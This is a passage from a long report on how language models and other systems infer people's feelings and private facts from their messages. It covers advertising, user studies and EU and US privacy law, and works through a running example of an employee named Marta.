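The worry that advertisers will target people when they feel low is older than language models. In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a confidential Facebook document that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or like a "failure". Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said that a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. The document shows that Facebook staff thought such knowledge would interest advertisers, but it doesn't show that anyone was ever sent an ad because of how they felt.

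It is also not well established that such an ad would work better. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published the best-known experiments on psychological targeting in 2017, but they tested stable traits. They used Facebook Likes to find probable extraverts and introverts, and showed them ads written for one of the two groups. Ads that matched the person's traits led to up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. In the campaign for a beauty retailer, about 3.1 million people saw the ads and 390 bought something, or roughly one in 8,000. Critics objected that Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw an ad, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

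Even if the 50% is right, it concerns what Marta is usually like and doesn't show whether an ad persuades her more easily on a day when she feels low. To test that, researchers would have to estimate people's moods repeatedly and randomly time messages to arrive either at an estimated low point or at another time. The test would depend on telling a person's bad days from her ordinary ones, which is what models do worst.

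An advertiser may not need to infer people's moods to reach them at weak moments. Gambling ads shown only at 2 a.m. will probably reach more tired and unhappy people than ads shown at noon. A language model with access to a woman's messages could add a reason to think that a particular night is worse than usual for her. If she has just told a friend that she can't pay her rent, the weak moment is explicit in her messages.

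### People who never agreed, and people who hold back

Marta's archive also contains information about her sister, her manager and the friend who works nights, none of whom agreed to anything when she connected her account. Google acknowledges in its Gemini notice that, to summarise an email from a named contact, it processes personal data about others that the user has made available. In the PRIVA-SEE study, the model made a correct guess about the pregnancy of a volunteer's sister-in-law.

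Cameras would bring more people into the analysis. AV Club's *Meta files patent to suck last ounce of joy* describes another Meta patent application, for glasses that would analyse the faces and actions of the wearer's friends to compile a highlight reel of the wearer's life. Friends could decline to buy the glasses and still be analysed. Inferences about them are also likely to be worse, since the system records them only when they are with the wearer and can't prompt them for answers.

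Other people may change their behaviour because they expect to be analysed. InternetUA quotes professor Tara Behrend's warning that a constant feeling of being watched can increase anxiety and contribute to burnout. According to the article, employees may start to monitor their own faces and spend some of their energy on looking right for the software. This is an expert's concern, not a measured effect of emotion recognition, but the mechanism is plausible and requires only that employees believe the software works, whether or not it does.

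It would also spoil the data. If everyone on her team learns to smile at the camera, a smile is no longer evidence of how someone feels, and the person who forgets to smile stands out. The harm could be greater outside work. Someone who fears that a chatbot will pass on what she tells it may leave out the suicidal thoughts she most needs to talk about.

### Does unreliable inference protect privacy?

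When a state leaves no distinctive trace, poor inference helps keep it private. A model that can't tell who is lonely may not expose anyone's loneliness. Similarly, an insurer who learns that Marta has a 31% chance of being severely stressed doesn't know that she is, and Marta can truthfully point out that such flags are usually wrong.

Unreliability in inferring emotions doesn't protect other secrets, because models often recover facts such as counselling, diagnoses, pregnancies and debts well. The argument that unreliability protects people also assumes that the harm comes from being known, but people who are wrongly flagged are harmed by the unreliability itself.

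A weak signal can also be worth money. Suppose a company could advertise a sleeping aid to a million people, of whom 100,000 sleep badly. Among those who see an ad, 2% of the bad sleepers and 0.2% of the others buy the product. Each ad costs 10 cents and each sale brings in $25. A poor detector flags 40% of the bad sleepers and 20% of everyone else.

| Who sees the ad | People | Sales | Cost | Income | Result |
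|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 3,800 | $100,000 | $95,000 | −$5,000 |
| Flagged people | 220,000 | 1,160 | $22,000 | $29,000 | +$7,000 |

The detector turns a loss into a profit although it is wrong about 82% of the people it flags. The advertiser has little reason to correct these mistakes because each one costs it only ten cents. If the list goes to a company that sets insurance premiums, the detector's accuracy is the same, but the 180,000 people it wrongly flagged may pay more for a problem they don't have.

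So a firm can rationally buy a system that is unfair to most of the individuals it describes. But not every such system is worth buying. With slightly different numbers, the flagged group would be no better than a random one, and a buyer who has seen only the seller's accuracy figure can't tell whether this is the case. For example, a seller could truthfully advertise that a model infers attributes from a mental-health conversation with 94.3% accuracy and leave out that it had three attempts.

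Critics can also exaggerate what these systems can do. Someone who warns that AI can now read our minds repeats the seller's claim, and may persuade employers that the product is worth buying and employees that they need to control their facial expressions. A more accurate warning is that these systems often recover facts people meant to keep private but guess badly at how people feel, and that organisations may have reasons to act on those guesses anyway.

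### Help that arrives early

Many of the same inferences could help people. Detecting that a driver is tired may lead him to stop before he has an accident. A hotel room with a refrigerator is useful to someone who has to keep insulin cool, even if the assistant requests it clumsily. Wang and colleagues note that people turn to chatbots for support because therapy is too expensive, unavailable nearby or stigmatised. A chatbot that recognises a crisis could direct them to a person.

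Evidence that inferring a state improves support is still weak. In the study of chatbots with access to data from a ring, stress fell more among ring wearers than in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Early help is still a plausible use, because a mistaken offer of help does less harm than a mistaken personnel decision. If Marta is fine, a private message asking whether she would like to talk to a counsellor takes only a few seconds of her time.

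But her employer could send that message to all 1,000 employees without reading anyone's email or storing a score. It would reach all 100 who are severely stressed, including the 20 the detector would miss. Detection has an advantage only when help is scarce. If the counsellors have time for 260 conversations, they would reach 80 of the severely stressed by using the detector, compared with about 26 by choosing people at random.

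Even then, much depends on who receives the list. If the flag appears only on Marta's screen, she can ignore it, correct it or act on it. If it goes to the counsellors, she has to trust them to keep it from her manager. If it goes to her manager first, the employees who most need help have good reason to hide that they need it.

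## What users accept, and what law and technology can restrict

People care a lot about who receives a guess about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Most were more curious than upset, but they were much less comfortable with advertisers using the guesses than with the chatbot's provider using them.

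### Eighteen people and 215 guesses

The researchers built a tool that extracts facts from the user's messages in an exported chat history, then draws conclusions from those facts. It gives each conclusion a confidence level and links to the messages that support it. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick note, mentions another fever and says she can still send some work that evening. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

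The tool sorted its inferences into six groups: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. From each group, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the one it ranked as most sensitive among the rest. Participants then rated these inferences from 1 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, comfort and other qualities.

The 18 participants rated 77% of the guesses as accurate, and their average comfort was 3.97, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one guess. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 guesses that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but expected. When the tool guessed that she might be socially isolated, one participant said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the guess, but she hadn't expected the tool to work it out from her earlier conversations.

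Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 guesses they considered inaccurate, and with only 15 of the 166 they considered accurate. A correction button could help with the 22 inaccurate guesses. For the other 15, which involved matters such as gender identity and unpublished research, participants would instead need a way to keep the guesses from others.

| Who uses the guess, and for what | All guesses | Relationships | Interests |
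|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants explained these differences in comfort by saying they had chosen to deal with the AI company. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so it is impossible to tell from the numbers which of the two bothered people more. Participants were least comfortable with guesses about relationships, the category closest to loneliness and support, regardless of who used them.

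Some participants objected to the evidence behind the tool's guesses. One had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. The tool also inferred a habit from another participant's single request. People wanted to correct such errors, restrict who could use accurate guesses, and let some guesses expire when a task was finished.

The study's 18 participants, 15 of whom used language models every day, can't represent the public, and anyone who distrusts chatbots has no chat history to analyse. As in PRIVA-SEE, participants also judged accuracy without seeing guesses about somebody else to compare. PRIVA-SEE's volunteers became less willing to share their data after seeing its guesses, while Monteiro and colleagues' participants were curious. These results may be compatible, because PRIVA-SEE asked about giving phone data to a social media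 company, and Monteiro and colleagues' participants were also wary of companies they hadn't chosen to confide in.

### Spotting a clue and removing it

People can withhold a clue only if they recognise it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and colleagues tested 240 American adults with short synthetic comments, each revealing one of eight attributes, such as occupation or place of birth. Participants read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

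They recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, from 67% for location down to 21% for occupation. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five answer options counted as "yes". Someone who answered "very likely" to everything would have scored 100%, so the researchers also used a stricter score:

score = ½ × (1 if the revealed attribute was recognised, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the other seven attributes ruled out)

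Participants averaged .58. The paper compares this with .40 for random answers, but a participant who gave the same answer every time, whether "very likely" or "very unlikely", would have scored .50. Participants therefore did only slightly better than someone could without reading the comments.

The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's on the same task. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details, found something to change in 78% of the comments. It succeeded with 24% of those when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it used more general terms.

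One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant's rewrite prevented this inference by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and leaving out the ornate decoration.

Wang and colleagues looked at the strategies in 124 of the rewrites. The most common, rewording a comment while keeping its content, worked in 37% of cases. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, generalising it in 67% and making it ambiguous in 71%, though only 14 rewrites used ambiguity. The researchers deliberately included similar numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages are probably too high for rewrites in general. The ranking is more useful, since it suggests that changing the facts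 disclosed works better than changing the phrasing.

Outside an experiment, nobody tells Marta which attribute a message reveals. If she asks ChatGPT to remove the clues, she has to give the original message to another company.

Rewriting can also fail later in a conversation, when the recipient asks a question. In *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models drafted replies for users with something to hide, in 792 invented situations. In one, an employee needs time off for a job interview and doesn't want the supervisor to know about the interview. The models either left out the sensitive detail, described it more generally or replaced it with a plausible alternative. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the recipient, asked two ordinary follow-up questions and then tried to guess the secret from the whole conversation.

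The table shows averages over the seven models. For leakage, an exact guess counts as 1 and a guess in the right category as 0.5. Usefulness is a model's rating, up to 1, of whether the reply achieved the user's aim and satisfied the recipient.

| Strategy | Leakage after follow-up | Usefulness | Increase in exact guesses due to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | .29 | .95 | 6.2 points |
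| Leave it out | .16 | .82 | 8.3 points |
| Generalise | .24 | .81 | 11.8 points |
| Replace it | .22 | .94 | 3.9 points |

General answers held up worst, perhaps because "a personal appointment" narrows the possibilities and invites another question. Xiao and colleagues favour replacement because it hides a good deal while keeping replies useful. But leaving the detail out leaked least, even after the follow-up questions.

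Replacement also means lying. If Marta tells her manager that she is going to the dentist, she has to remember the story, and the false appointment may enter her profile as a fact. Rewriting "Are you awake?" would not change its 2:07 a.m. time stamp either.

### Limiting access, storage and use

Permissions act at the first step by controlling which data an app can access. If an app can't open Marta's photos, it can't interpret her face at the restaurant. But reducing the amount of data protects people less than they might expect, because a few items can contain much of the evidence, as GraphProfiler's citations showed. Withholding phone data would not necessarily have protected GLOBEM's students either, since predictions from their Fitbit summaries alone were often just as good. A permission is most useful when it blocks access to the records that would support a particular guess. Marta's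 permissions still can't stop her friend from giving an app access to his copy of their conversation.

Processing data on a person's own device keeps the files from reaching the company that made the model. Ding and colleagues similarly ran open-weight models on their own computers, so no company received the adolescents' messages. But the model still makes the inference, and the result can leave the device. The assistants in the InferPriv test revealed insomnia and diabetes through hotel requests, and they could have sent the same requests if they had been running on a phone. Local processing also does little to protect Marta from her employer if the device is a work laptop that the employer manages.

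Keeping users' files for only a short time would reduce what a buyer acquires from a bankrupt chatbot company and stop a system from combining this year's messages with those from five years ago. This works only if the company also deletes the summaries, notes and guesses it derived from the files. Otherwise, a note that a user sleeps badly can remain after the message it came from is deleted.

Deleting old data can also make later estimates less accurate. A system needs data on Marta's ordinary weeks to detect an unusual one. Wu and colleagues' stress estimates, for example, improved when a model could search for similar earlier days. A company that deletes her history but keeps estimating her stress may therefore expose less of her past but be wrong about her more often. It could avoid those additional errors by stopping the estimates too.

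Showing people the guesses comes late in the process, but it can still interrupt the step from a guess to its use. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used the links to their messages to work out whether a mistake came from a misread context or had no basis at all. The researchers propose different choices at three points:

1. When a system makes a guess, the user can accept or reject it.
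2. While the system stores the guess, the user can correct it, restrict it or let it expire.
3. Before anyone else receives it, the user can approve the recipient and the purpose.

Participants described and sketched the controls they wanted, but the study didn't test whether these would reduce errors or leaks. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that asking for permission before every action could become an unreasonable burden. Someone who sees thirty requests a day may approve them all without reading them. The controls also work only if the company follows the user's choices. Marta can't inspect software that her employer has chosen, so she needs legal protection.

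### Faces, voices and text under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. It covers companies that sell such systems as well as employers and schools that use them.

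How far it reaches depends largely on biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial images are one example. The wording of the ban itself doesn't mention biometric data. But the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" does, and the European Commission argues in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that the ban should have a similar scope. The distinction has large consequences for Marta:

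| System at Marta's workplace | Position under the Commission's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Counts how often she smiles | Outside the ban, because it infers no emotion |
| Detects from a driver's eyes that he is tired | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Concludes from her voice that she is angry | Within the ban |
| Infers an emotion from the way she types | Within the ban |
| Concludes from the words of her email that she is angry | Outside, because the words aren't biometric data |

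HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines cover keystrokes. Marta's employer could therefore violate the Act by analysing how she types a message, but not by analysing what it says.

The Commission's argument from consistency is reasonable, but the opposing argument is also strong. Lawmakers defined emotion recognition systems in one article but used broader words in the ban, perhaps deliberately. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the ban includes text.

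The distinction also doesn't match how reliable the inferences are. One of the Act's reasons for the ban is that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and within the same person. That applies to Marta's two-line emails as much as to her face. Voice and facial analysis may still be harder to escape, because people can choose their words more easily than they can control their expressions all day.

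The exceptions are narrow. The Commission interprets the medical exception as covering treatment and similar purposes. It doesn't accept general monitoring of stress at work as a health measure, and an employer can't change that by calling the monitoring a wellbeing programme. A system that warns a pilot about fatigue doesn't need an exception, because fatigue isn't an emotion.

Outside work and education, systems that infer emotions from biometric data are legal but count as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. An amendment to the Act postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* says the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment also added two prohibitions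 from 2 December 2026, concerning sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. These don't extend the emotion ban to text.

### When a guess counts as health data

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the emotion ban can still break other laws. The most important is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to text as much as to voice. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a stored guess that Marta is lonely is her personal data.

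Under the GDPR, using personal data to predict someone's work performance, health or behaviour counts as profiling. A company needs a legal ground to do this, must tell the people concerned and must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. Health data has stronger protection, and a company may generally use it only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. An employee's consent is doubtful when refusing could harm her position.

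Three rulings show how far this protection extends to inferences:

- In *OT* (2022), the court held that publishing a partner's name could disclose sensitive data, because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.
- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the protection of sensitive data doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines were health data even if the customer only probably needed them herself.

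A company that infers depression from Marta's messages therefore can't avoid these rules by arguing that its guess was uncertain or wrong. It is less clear which feelings count as health data. Depression does, while irritation on a Monday morning probably doesn't. Stress lies somewhere between them, and none of the three rulings defines the boundary.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. A stress score that largely determined whether Marta kept her job could fall under the same rule. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people affected by such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. The rule may not cover a manager who only glances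 at a score before giving the new delivery route to someone else.

Parts of the GDPR may change. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a reform on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but it still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' data rights. As of early December 2026, the existing rules still applied.

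### A stress meter for Slack and Teams

An Italian case shows how data protection law can restrict the text analysis that the Commission leaves outside the emotion ban. The company Myndoor sells a plug-in that estimates an employee's stress from the messages they write in the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, and offers suggestions. The employer pays for the service, and each employee decides whether to use it.

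Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation after press reports that public bodies were using the plug-in, and inspected the company in June 2025. In its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026*, the authority found no violation. The employer couldn't see anyone's messages or individual results, and the authority approved of this separation.

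However, an employer could ask for a weekly report on the combined stress level of all employees who used the plug-in, provided there were at least ten. Only one employer had received such a report, and it had no other information that could identify the users. The authority still warned Myndoor that future reports could violate data protection law, because it couldn't rule out that another employer would identify the users. It told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning anything about users' data, even indirectly.

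A simple calculation shows why a minimum of ten may be too few. Suppose ten employees have an average stress score of 40 out of 100. The following week Marta starts using the plug-in, and the average of the eleven rises to 44. If the others' scores haven't changed, hers is

11 × 44 − 10 × 40 = 84

In practice the other scores would vary, so the result would be only an estimate. But a manager who knew Marta had just joined could still learn something about her from a report that named nobody.

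The authority based its warning partly on an Italian rule that forbids employers to collect information irrelevant to an employee's work, which the authority takes to include emotional state. It also said employers could not pursue Myndoor's stated aims of preventive medicine and diagnosis, which Italian workplace law reserves for the company doctor. This reasoning did not depend on the accuracy of the stress estimates, and the authority expressly left their scientific reliability aside.

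The authority also cited the AI Act's emotion ban in its reasoning, although Myndoor analyses text. It didn't discuss the Commission's view that the ban covers only biometric data, and its formal warning cites only data protection and national rules. The case therefore does little to show that the AI Act covers text, but it is good evidence that an authority can restrict such analysis without the Act. The outcome could be different in countries without Italy's rule about irrelevant information.

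### Rules in American states

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so protection depends largely on state law. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business produced them itself. People can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers information the business collected from the person, which arguably excludes inferences the business made itself.

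California's law also protects employees, unlike most other states' general privacy laws. Regulations in force since January 2026 require a covered business to assess the risks when it systematically observes workers and uses automated processing to infer traits such as their health or reliability. This requirement doesn't ban the practice.

Colorado's rules generally require consent before a business infers a mental-health condition, religion or sexual orientation from other data. A business can make some inferences about adults without consent if, among other conditions, it deletes them within 24 hours and doesn't share them. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning, so shopping records can become health data when a company uses them to identify someone as depressed. The act also lets people sue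 over violations.

Neither Colorado's nor Washington's law protects Marta as an employee. Even for consumers, Colorado requires consent only for certain sensitive categories of data, and Washington's law covers only health data. At least one of the laws would therefore cover a guess that someone has depression, but both might exclude a guess that she felt lonely last week.

### How to correct a claim about a feeling

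Marta can correct her employer's name in a profile by showing her contract, but she has no comparable document if the profile wrongly lists her as lonely. The simplest solution is to let her own answer replace the guess. That suits a personal assistant, because she has little reason to mislead it and a wrong answer would mostly affect her. The chatbot in the ring study similarly put the wearer's account ahead of the sensor data.

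Stressed employees have every reason to deny being stressed, as an employer might object, but that doesn't make the software's guess reliable. If an employer can't trust either the denial or the guess, it is better to stop using both.

A company could also argue that the entry "the model estimates a 31% probability of severe stress" needs no correction, because it accurately records the model's estimate even if Marta is calm. But in *Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. Hungary's asylum register listed a transgender man as female. The court held that the authority had to correct the entry if it was inaccurate for the register's purpose, and that it could ask for relevant evidence but not for proof of surgery. If a company keeps its estimate to know how Marta feels, an accurate record of a wrong estimate doesn't serve that purpose. A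 court might still treat a passing feeling differently from gender identity.

Other rights under the GDPR don't require Marta to prove how she feels. If she disputes an entry, she can demand that the company restrict its use of the data while it checks, and it may have nothing to check a feeling against. She can also have a statement added to incomplete data. If the company profiles her on the basis of its own legitimate interests, she can object, and it then has to show compelling reasons to continue. California offers a weaker protection, under which a business that refuses to correct health information has to let the person add a written statement.

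Correcting a guess can reveal more about a person than the guess itself. If a system wrongly infers that Marta is lonely, she might have to describe her friends and how often she sees them to correct it, which would give the company better material for its next inference. If she deletes the guess instead, the system may make it again a week later from the same messages. To prevent that, the company would have to store an instruction not to guess whether she is lonely, and that instruction could itself suggest that the subject is sensitive. A default rule against guessing anyone's feelings would reveal nothing about her in particular.

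Feelings also change, so a correct answer can later become wrong. A stored label such as "sleeps badly" therefore needs a date and an expiry, whereas "On Friday, Marta said that a concert had kept her up" remains an accurate record of what she said.
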